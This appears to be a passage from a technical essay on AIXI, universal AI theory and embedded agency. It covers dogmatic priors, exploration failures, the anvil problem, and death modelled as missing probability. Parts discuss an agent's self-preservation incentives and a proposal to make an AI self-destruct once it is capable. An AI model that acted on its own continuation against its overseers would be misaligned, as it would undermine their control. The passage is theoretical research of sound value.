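An agent chooses between two levers at each time step. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2 and the right lever gives 1. To build an AIXI that always pulls the left lever, we can use a method from Leike and Hutter that works for almost any computable policy. In this case, the method has four steps.

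1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent pulls left. If the agent ever pulls right, ν returns zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. A program can approximate ν from below, so ν belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class.
3. Make a new prior, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, with ε = 0.01. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so this is still a universal prior. Relative to each other, ν has about 99% of the weight and ξ about 1%.
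4. Let the agent run. While it pulls left, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no evidence can change the 99 to 1 ratio.

Suppose the agent has pulled left for a while, and ξ now predicts a value of 0.2 for continuing. The agent compares its options:

| | Share of the weight | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν (right leads to hell) | 0.990 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ξ (ordinary mixture) | 0.0099 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
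| Combined | | 0.2 | at most 0.0099 |

AIXI keeps pulling the left lever even though the right one gives five times the reward. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI follow whatever policy we chose, by making it expect hell if it deviates. AIXI departs from that policy only if the expected future reward under ξ falls to about ε, when it has little to lose. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, we can choose ε so small that this never happens, so any policy is the behaviour of AIXI on some machine.

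They also describe an indifference prior, under which AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. Their machine treats the first m bits of each program as a mask, where m is the agent's lifetime, and combines the agent's actions with the mask before passing them to the rest of the program. All masks have equal weight, so the machine in effect encrypts the actions with a one-time pad, and what the agent receives does not depend on what it does. This example is more contrived, since every program on that machine must be at least m bits long.

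### Why prediction survives a bad machine

Solomonoff prediction is much less sensitive than AIXI to changes in its prior. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the predictor fails to favour the correct bit at most 1,000 times. Diluting its prior by the same factor of 200 adds less than eight bits to the program's effective length, so the limit rises to at most 1,008, whatever we mix into the prior.

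A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so a bad hypothesis soon makes a false prediction and loses its weight. But an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. In the lever example, ν is wrong only about the right lever, and the agent never pulls that lever because ν has most of the weight. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy. But it doesn't always learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

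This can make AIXI bad even at prediction when it is rewarded for predicting. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and we give it a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. If it cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at this task under any universal prior, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

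### Optimal in the end

A more forgiving standard overlooks early mistakes and requires an agent to do as well as possible eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

as t grows, where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step t and $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

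Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010) disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and the result covers any agent with a fixed prior. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

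*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. The agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other, a gamble, gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the gamble always giving 0 and 1/4 to its giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later values of i. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and values are scaled so that receiving 0.5 forever has a value of 0.5.

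At the start, trying the gamble once and returning to the sure reward if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This beats 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the gamble at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the gamble never pays has risen to 102/103. Trying again costs a step of sure reward and is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

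which is less than 0.5. The sure reward tells the agent nothing new about the gamble, so the calculation gives the same answer at every later step and the agent never tries again. If the gamble starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time.

This prior is not perverse, and it gives the true environment a positive probability. Yet *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still describes AIXI as eventually behaving optimally in any true environment with nonzero prior probability, a claim that Orseau's result rules out.

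AIXI's defenders have a positive result for some smaller classes of environments. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent that considers only environments of this kind is strongly asymptotically optimal if it plans further and further ahead as time passes. The agent can recover from any mistake in such an environment, so if it is patient enough, it can explore without lasting harm.

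### Forcing the agent to explore

If AIXI explores too little, we could make it explore more. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that mostly acts on the first hypothesis in its list to fit its history, but sometimes takes random actions. At step n it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n and continues for about log n steps. This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments under ordinary geometric discounting. They also prove that even weak optimality can be impossible for an agent whose planning horizon grows in proportion to its age.

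They also prove that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. An optimal agent must eventually stop trying long runs of down, say after step T. Another environment is identical up to step T, but a long enough run of down after T earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent behaves the same way in this environment, so it never discovers the higher reward.

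This proof assumes that the agent's policy is a fixed function, so whoever designs the second environment can know T. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, to which the proof doesn't apply because it explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon stays bounded. Another remedy is Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends for AIXI's failures. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it.

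Asymptotic optimality is achievable, but AIXI lacks it. This would be a strong objection to AIXI if asymptotic optimality were clearly desirable.

### Traps

The definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that falls into a pit it can't leave would therefore count as optimal, as Lattimore and Hutter admitted in 2011, because no policy could do better from there.

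Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose the agent has jumped off a roof a few times. Everything it has seen is consistent with a computable environment in which one more jump brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and it can't if it never jumps again. After the next jump fails, the same argument applies to the one after that. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and with endless attempts the chance falls to zero.

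The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world gives near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The conclusion is that any given event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They defend the term by noting that even a pen gives a person this capacity, as mental hospitals recognise. An agent could reach this condition by making its surroundings safe only if it removed every recognisable opportunity for even a small chance of destruction. It is hard to imagine an agent doing that while remaining able to do much in the real world.

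Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's tendency to stop exploring "reasonable behavior" because exploring can be dangerous. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have tested it. They propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more often it defers to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, and it depends on having a mentor who avoids dangerous experiments.

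Failing to be asymptotically optimal is therefore a weak objection to AIXI. Leike and Hutter had already noted that weakly optimal agents must take actions that they themselves consider very likely to be dangerous. But avoiding reckless exploration doesn't make AIXI's choices good. They may be too timid or too bold, depending on the prior. (Death is a special kind of trap, because it also ends the agent's ability to learn.)

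### Could we choose a natural machine?

A defender can say that the dogmatic prior comes from an absurd choice of the universal machine U, since nobody would build AIXI on a machine designed to make it pull the wrong lever, and that the problem would disappear on a natural machine.

It is hard to say what "natural" means. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable ranking of universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another. He found that none exists. We could instead require that U and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. But we would still have to choose the reference machine, and the requirement wouldn't exclude dogmatic machines, because the recipe for one is short. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs by adding about seven bits to each. For the ordinary machine to simulate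 the dogmatic one, the translation program mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and "always pull left" has a short description.

The reply still has some merit. In most programming languages, a program in which pulling right leads to hell is about as long as one in which it leads to heaven. The two possibilities would roughly cancel, and the agent would act on ordinary evidence. This suggests that extreme dogmatism is an artefact of the construction, but it doesn't prove that any particular machine is safe. It also doesn't solve the loss of exploration, since Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior.

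### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction have a better answer to the question of which machine to use. They say the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this answer conflicts with another one they rely on.

After a long run of zeros, a predictor based on a familiar machine predicts another zero. A predictor based on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine may predict ones from then on, because that machine has a shorter program for zeros followed by ones than for zeros alone. The convergence reply is that both predictors give every computable sequence some probability, so by a standard theorem their predictions will almost surely converge. Critics also object that neither predictor is computable. The approximation reply is that we can use a computable substitute and aim for the ideal.

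But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives some computable sequence probability zero. Two computable substitutes can rule out different sequences, and then the theorem no longer guarantees agreement. Suppose one computable predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain of endless zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while the second gives it a probability of one. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. We could require all substitutes to rule out the same things, but this would assume something about the world beyond its computability, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

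A referee objected to Neth that the approximations are only tools for estimating the agent's real probabilities. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could hold an uncomputable prior, but doubts that any physical agent can.

Someone who uses Solomonoff's prior only as a standard of comparison doesn't need to hold that prior themselves, so Neth's doubt about physical agents doesn't affect them. But they still have to specify which universal machine defines the prior, and convergence helps only if they can wait for enough data.

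The convergence reply doesn't work for AIXI, even with unlimited computation. The lever example shows that two AIXIs defined with different universal Turing machines can behave differently forever in the same environment.

### Optimal by its own beliefs

Neth points out that none of this troubles subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses an agent's own assumptions and never expected all reasonable people to end up agreeing. A defender of AIXI could take the same position. In the forum thread *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one participant suggests that even if no prior is correct, there may still be "the right prior for me". On this view the dogmatic AIXI makes no mistake, because it is reasonable for an agent that is 99% sure the right lever leads to hell to leave that lever alone.

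This defence is sound, but it means abandoning the claim, made in 2000, that AIXI is the most intelligent "unbiased" agent. It also weakens the comparison with Shannon. Perfect secrecy is also defined using a prior, the eavesdropper's beliefs about the message. But the one-time pad achieves it for any such prior, while AIXI's policy is the best one only for the prior it started with.

AIXI is still optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of its universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states this in nearly the same terms, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls this property, Bayes-optimality, "the defining feature of AIXI". The property doesn't depend on rewards, since *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that an optimal policy still exists if we replace the sum of rewards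 with any continuous utility function, roughly one that gives nearly equal values to histories that agree for long enough.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal almost by definition, but Bayes-optimality still determines exactly how much an agent with given beliefs should explore. In the gamble example, the agent should try early and give up later. Bayes-optimality does not imply that the agent will do well in its actual environment. *From AGI to ASI* calls uncomputability "the big crux" for AIXI, but a faster computer wouldn't help with the separate problem of choosing a universal machine. Anyone who uses AIXI as a standard has to choose a machine and defend the choice, and so far nobody has found a principled way to do that.

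## In what sense does AIXI stand outside its world?

The results about AIXI's optimality assume that the agent and its world are separate. Critics call this assumption Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different kinds of substance. Hutter accepts the label. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as "a Cartesian dualist that believes it is interacting with an environment from the outside". The label covers four separate assumptions, so a reply that deals with one can leave the others unanswered.

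### The video-game player

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates agents like AIXI with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, so he is unsure only which one it is. He never has to think about himself. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it. A robot in a warehouse is in Emmy's position.

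| Assumption | Alexei | A robot in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed channels: only actions and percepts cross the boundary | The screen and controller are his only contact with the game | Passing forklifts shake its chip, and a nearby radio picks up the chip's signals |
| Fixed policy: nothing in the world can overwrite how the agent chooses | Nothing in the game can alter his brain | A voltage spike can corrupt its memory |
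| Free thinking: thought costs nothing and leaves no physical trace | His thinking uses up nothing in the game | Planning drains its battery and heats the room |
| Greater power: the agent can out-compute any environment it considers | He can hold every possible game in his head | It works alongside robots of the same model |

AIXI's formula places the agent outside its world in four ways. The environment programs take in actions and return percepts, and the agent and environment exchange nothing else. Each future maximum in the formula assumes that the agent will still be there, doing the same calculation with an accurate record of the past. The cycle counter advances only when the agent acts, however long it thinks. The last sum runs over all programs, and no program could compute it.

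Some of these assumptions can hold while others fail. In a chess tournament, for example, no move can change a chess program's code, but the program's clock runs while it computes, and its opponent may be another copy of the same program.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are programs. For AIXI to appear inside one of them, that program would have to compute what AIXI does next. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can do this. If one could, an environment containing it could reward AIXI only for departing from the program's predictions. If that environment had a prior weight of 1/1000, AIXI would depart from the predictions at the latest once it expected less than 0.001 reward from continuing to follow them.

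AIXI also considers environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, but these still don't include AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that a deterministic environment of this kind is computable, because we can run the approximation until the probability of one outcome passes one half, and that outcome must be the right one. The same argument applies to a deterministic agent.

AIXI and its environments are on different levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. A program can compute the environments or approximate them from below, but AIXI is at best limit computable, even if a small error is allowed. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environment.

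Making AIXI computable doesn't place it among the programs it considers. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, but it needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle itself. With l = 1,000, it exceeds its own time limit by a factor of about $10^{301}$.

The same thing happens on a much smaller scale in an example from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016). Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any round by defecting, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other's policy belongs to a family in which a player cooperates until some step t, or until its opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best policy given these beliefs is to cooperate until the opponent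 seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect. This policy is also in the family, so each player's hypotheses can include the other's actual policy. If the family also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best policy is no longer in the family. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its environment".

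### When two AIXIs meet

If two AIXIs play a repeated game, each is part of the other's environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats the general problem this way, combining the game and the other players into a single environment for each agent. An agent has a grain of truth if its hypothesis class includes that environment. Neither AIXI has one, because no program can compute the other's policy.

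Leike and colleagues cite a famous theorem about infinitely repeated games. If the players all act optimally given their beliefs, and all give some probability to the policies the others are really using, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by switching to another policy. The theorem doesn't apply to two AIXIs, so it doesn't guarantee that their play will converge in this way.

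The two AIXIs might still play well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI keeps one guarantee when the true environment is missing from its hypothesis class. Its predictions are worse than those of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed total amount. So if a simple program can predict the other AIXI fairly well, AIXI will soon predict it about as well. But all the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is in the class. Without that assumption, an agent's beliefs can swing between hypotheses forever, and it can be badly wrong about hidden causes even while it predicts well.

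Simulating each other would not help, because each simulation would have to contain a simulation of the first player, and so on without end. Nor would it help that the players are identical. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses two copies of the same agent that each choose once whether to cooperate. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of its twin's will defect, and so will the twin, although both would earn more by cooperating. AIXI's beliefs cover environments that may contain other agents but never AIXI itself, so it has no way to represent that the two choices must match. (Philosophers disagree about whether it should cooperate even if it knew.)

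The assumption that an agent is more powerful than its environment therefore fails, even as an approximation, when the agent lives among its equals. Unlimited computation would not make the assumption true, because its equals would have unlimited computation too. Leike and colleagues avoid the problem by using a reflective oracle to change the hypothesis class, but AIXI as Hutter defined it has no such oracle.

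### One fixed link between experience and world

Rob Bensinger, drawing on Yudkowsky's arguments, thinks the problem lies in how AIXI connects its experience to the world. His *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) is a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He argues that AIXI considers infinitely many programs but has only one rule for relating them to its experience: its percept is what the environment program prints. Bensinger calls this rule a "bridge axiom". No evidence can change it, since AIXI relies on it whenever it compares a program with the evidence.

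Humans can change their minds about how their brains relate to their experiences. Bensinger imagines wondering what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him. He can study its effects on mice and on other people's brains, use his beliefs about how his own brain relates to his experiences to guess what those other brains are experiencing, and then apply the result to himself. AIXI can study the same brains and predict them at least as well, but it can't apply the result to itself, because it has no hypothesis in which its own thinking is the same kind of process as what happens in those brains.

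The fixed rule is less restrictive than it sounds. AIXI's percepts are numbers from a camera, so a program has to simulate the warehouse, find the robot in it, and print what the robot's camera registers. Two programs can have the same physics but differ in these last two steps, for example in whether the lens has a scratch, and AIXI can learn which is right. A reader of Bensinger's dialogue made a similar point with a magnifying glass. If everything looks upside down through the glass but the floor is still underfoot, AIXI will conclude that the glass flips the image. The reader asked why we should treat a retina differently from a pair of reading glasses.

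AIXI can model a scratch on a retina, because it can have hypotheses about everything that happens to light before it becomes a percept. But it has no hypotheses about what happens to the percept afterwards, when the agent stores it, compares it with predictions and chooses an action. An embedded agent does all this in a brain or a chip, and the scratch could be there instead.

Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI treats the environment as if it had a slot for the agent to fit into. They describe an alternative with three parts: what the agent knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and it isn't how they imagine babies learning. Bensinger has identified something that AIXI lacks, but he concedes that nobody has shown that a prior over simple universes and simple bridges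 would give better results.

### Interference as just another environment

Three AIXI researchers commented on drafts of Bensinger's argument, and he published their comments without their names. One rejected the claim that AIXI can't reason about changes to its own machinery.

The specialist imagines AIXI running on a miraculous chip in a robot. Suppose that after step 718 someone rewires the robot so that the command for the left arm moves the right arm. AIXI sends the left-arm command and sees the right arm move. If μ is the original environment and f converts the commands that AIXI sends into the ones that the robot carries out, AIXI now faces the environment

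$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \mu(e_{1:t} \mid f(a_{1:t}))$$

where $a_{1:t}$ and $e_{1:t}$ are the actions and percepts up to step t. If programs can compute both μ and f, a program can compute $\mu_f$, so the rewired world was among AIXI's hypotheses from the start. Describing the rewiring might take 30 extra bits, which makes this hypothesis about a billion times less probable than the plain one. But the first movement of the wrong arm rules out the plain one. The same argument covers tampering with the sensors. The specialist admits that AIXI could not understand interference that no program can compute, but adds that no computable agent could either.

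This is a good reply, and it even covers some cases where the world destroys the agent's policy. Suppose a vandal replaces the chip with one that makes the robot walk in circles. AIXI can model this as an environment that ignores all commands from then on and moves the robot in circles. A program can compute such an environment, and AIXI can correctly estimate in advance how much reward it would lose. Bensinger therefore goes too far when he says that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its future behaviour depends on a changeable object.

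The reply fails if the damage leaves AIXI running. Suppose the vandal only wipes the robot's memory at step 718. The chip still computes AIXI's formula, but from an empty record, so the robot behaves like a new AIXI. An environment program could predict this robot only by computing AIXI's choices, which no program can do. The specialist's remark that uncomputable interference defeats everybody doesn't rescue the reply, because wiping a memory is simple damage. A larger computer can still calculate what an ordinary computer will do after its memory is wiped, but the same damage to AIXI has uncomputable results. AIXI can approximate those results with computable guesses, but Bensinger is right that when it plans with its own future choices, it always assumes they will rest on a complete and accurate memory.

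Leaks from the chip divide in a similar way. If a rival reads the robot's next move off the chip just before the robot makes it, the environment is an ordinary one, because the rival's response depends only on the move. But if the rival instead reads how the robot would act tomorrow in various circumstances, the rival's response today depends on something that no program can compute in general.

The specialist's reply doesn't address the time and other resources that thinking takes. The miraculous chip does uncomputable work and never needs an upgrade. AIXI could learn that the robot's battery runs down and send the robot to the charger in time. But AIXI can't choose how long to think, because thinking is not one of its actions. It can't settle for a rough plan when a forklift is approaching, as every real agent sometimes must. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it would presumably be important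 for a general AI to know that its computations are subject to the laws of physics.

### Complete and partial self-models

One complaint about AIXI is that it does not appear among its own hypotheses. The specialist replied that no agent, human or otherwise, fully understands itself, but had no formal version of this claim.

An agent can have a complete description of itself without knowing everything that follows from it. A program can access its complete source code by a standard trick called quining, and Leike and colleagues use such programs in their construction. But no program can use its code to work out its own next choice and then choose differently. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about knowledge of the universe. An agent much smaller than the world could know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions, and still work out their consequences only very roughly.

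Xia uses a similar idea to defend AIXI. Mathematicians are computable, as far as we know, but often reason about uncomputable agents, so some of AIXI's programs must contain mathematicians thinking about AIXI. Bensinger replies that this doesn't help AIXI unless it has a reason to trust those programs over others. AIXI trusts a program only for predicting percepts, and a program can contain a correct theory of AIXI without predicting percepts any better.

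AIXI's lack of a complete self-model is a weak objection, because humans are embedded agents and lack one too. A better question is whether AIXI can have a useful partial model of itself, and it can have one of its body. One of Bensinger's readers, who had discussed the matter with Hutter, understood him to think that an agent will model itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hand when they write. The agent would then have a model of its hardware, "except perhaps the part that produces and stores" its actions. Xia proposes to cover that part as well, with a scanner that reads the chip's transistors and sends the results to AIXI as percepts.

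The scanner would help less than Xia hopes. Actions are inputs to AIXI's environment programs, so a program's weight doesn't depend on how well it predicts them. The scanner's readings are percepts, so AIXI would favour programs that roughly describe how the chip works. But when AIXI plans, it still assumes that each of its future actions will be the one that maximises expected total reward, whatever those programs imply the chip will do. It could therefore have a good theory of the chip in the robot and never use it to predict its own choices.

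An agent that predicts its own choices can be unable to evaluate an option it is certain it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and that knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the five. To find the expected value of taking the ten, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the ten, which is zero. AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its next action as a free choice and never assigns it a probability. Anyone who gives AIXI a model of how it chooses has to give it another way to compare its options.

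## Would AIXI drop an anvil on its own head?

Critics of AIXI often make their case with a story in which we find a portal to a universe of unlimited computing power and use it to run AIXI in a laboratory robot. We reward it for scientific discoveries, and it makes so many that we let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. This version of the story is Bensinger's. He takes the name "anvil problem" from Yudkowsky, and thinks AIXI would make this kind of mistake no matter how much computing power it had.

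Nobody can run the experiment, so everything depends on what we can work out about AIXI's expectations.

### The argument in four steps

1. AIXI expects its percepts to continue. It values an action by the rewards that its hypotheses predict, and its hypotheses are programs that supply percepts.
2. A program in which some event ends the percepts, or replaces them with nothing forever, needs extra bits to describe the ending. A program that carries on as before is shorter.
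3. Experience can't make up the difference. AIXI has received a percept in every cycle of its life, so both programs have predicted its history equally well.
4. AIXI therefore gives the ending too little probability and takes too little care of the hardware that keeps it going.

Bensinger at first made a stronger claim in step 1, that AIXI has no hypotheses in which its percepts end. This is wrong, because AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that print a few percepts and then print nothing more. But *The Problem with AIXI* also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need this claim. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI, offers to add a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s that make up the percepts, and to delete every program that prints anything else after a 2, so that a 2 behaves like death. Bensinger replies that AIXI, having seen only 0s and 1s, would still favour the shorter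 programs that never print a 2.

Xia points out that a good predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect a 2 and then zeros forever, so an ending in zeros isn't always a surprise. Bensinger doubts that a whole life of percepts would point towards zero as clearly, because every run of 0s in AIXI's past eventually gave way to a 1, and every punishment stopped. He compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them in several implausible ways one morning. They might avoid the toaster, but they would hardly conclude that the universe will end if they use it again.

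### Ten bits or two

How much this matters depends on how many more bits the fatal hypothesis needs than the harmless one. Suppose AIXI has only two hypotheses about dropping the anvil. In the harmless one, the anvil bounces off, and AIXI earns a reward of 0.5 for an interesting experiment and then 100 over the rest of its life. In the fatal one, AIXI's percepts end and it earns nothing more. If AIXI leaves the anvil alone, it earns 100 under either hypothesis. If the fatal hypothesis is b bits longer, it has $2^{-b}$ times the weight of the harmless one.

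| Extra bits | Probability that the anvil is fatal | Expected reward for dropping it | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 100.4 | Drops it |
| 8 | 0.004 | 100.1 | Drops it |
| 7 | 0.008 | 99.7 | Leaves it |
| 2 | 0.2 | 80.4 | Leaves it |

At ten extra bits, AIXI risks its whole future for half a point, which is the correct decision given its beliefs, but at two it would not take the risk. A longer or richer future makes AIXI more careful, but only slowly. With 1,000 points to lose instead of 100, it starts taking the risk at about 11 extra bits instead of between 7 and 8.

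AIXI also needs a reason to drop the anvil. It doesn't seek information for its own sake, so if the experiment offers no reward and no useful information, even a one in a thousand chance of losing all future reward is enough to stop it.

### Which part does the anvil hit?

The extra bits in step 2 are an assumption. Bensinger says that a program which ends in nothing will always be longer than some program that matches the same history and then prints something else. This is plausible for a program that continues a pattern, because it has to specify where the pattern stops. But after years in a laboratory, AIXI's best programs would probably simulate the laboratory, locate the robot in it, and print what the robot's camera registers. When the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, the signal goes dead and the program prints zeros, without needing an instruction to stop. A program that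 kept printing pictures of the laboratory would need the extra bits, because it would have to get the pictures from somewhere other than the simulated camera.

So AIXI might be quite careful with its camera. It might also look after its motors, as Xia suggests, because it can learn that its actions achieve nothing when a motor has failed. Bensinger answers that AIXI could still expect to affect the world in some other way after losing its body, perhaps by using telepathy to lift objects too heavy for the robot. AIXI does have such hypotheses, but telepathy takes bits to describe too, and nothing in AIXI's experience supports it.

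Damage to the chip alone is a harder case. Suppose a technician's screwdriver slips and destroys the chip that runs AIXI, but leaves the camera and motors intact. AIXI's programs take its actions as input, so a program has to feed them into the simulated robot somewhere, and the obvious place is the wire from the chip to the motors. After the accident, this program can still put actions on the wire, so it predicts that the robot will see and move as well as before, even with a ruined chip. For this kind of damage step 2 looks right, because a program needs extra instructions to stop the actions when the chip breaks. An anvil that flattens the whole robot is therefore probably less of a danger to AIXI than an accident that destroys only the chip.

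Nobody has calculated the lengths of these programs, which depend on the choice of universal machine. Both sides rely on unproven intuitions about which programs are short.

### Death as missing probability

The programs that fall silent give AIXI a second way to expect an ending. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss, the probability that goes missing because of these programs, as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the agent takes action a after history h, the loss in environment ν is

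$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. A policy chooses an action only after it receives a percept. If no percept comes, the cycle stops, and the agent sees nothing more and does nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter explain the gap in the same way, by saying that the interaction may terminate at a finite time.

Death could also be defined as a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward. They add a percept with a reward of 0 to the environment. Whenever the original environment would have gone silent, the new one returns this percept forever, whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because every term this adds to the sum is zero. AIXI therefore acts as if death were an endless series of zero rewards,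 although this is not part of its definition.

A small example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows how this affects a choice. A safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts $2^{-t}$ as much. An agent that always plays safe has a value of 1. An agent that always takes the risk survives to collect its reward at step t with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

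$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If AIXI knew it was in this environment, it would act safely, even without any concept of a body or a brain.

### Moving the zero

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do, but under the death reading it can. Suppose an agent has ten cycles left and can either earn 0.7 in each or jump off a roof and die immediately. Ignoring discounting, staying is worth 7 and jumping is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying is worth −3. Jumping is still worth 0 because there are no rewards after death to subtract from, so the agent jumps.

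AIμ is Hutter's name for an agent that knows its true environment from the start. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids certain immediate death whenever another action has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Death counts as zero reward, which makes it the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

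They suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An AI system with negative rewards would want to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, which might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They admit that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly harmless way to die.

A designer who wants a self-preserving AIXI can choose non-negative rewards, or add an explicit death state and set its reward, so this problem is fixable. But whether AIXI avoids death depends on where someone put the zero on the reward scale, a choice most designers would consider arbitrary.

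### The survivor's confidence

Knowing how bad death is doesn't help AIXI much if it misjudges the probability of dying, and Martin and colleagues show that it gets worse at judging this probability the longer it survives. A dangerous environment μ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, made by removing the chance of death and scaling up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each time AIXI survives a cycle in which μ gave it a chance L of dying, the odds it assigns to μ against the safe twin are multiplied by 1 − L. These odds can never go up, because only AIXI's death would favour μ, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

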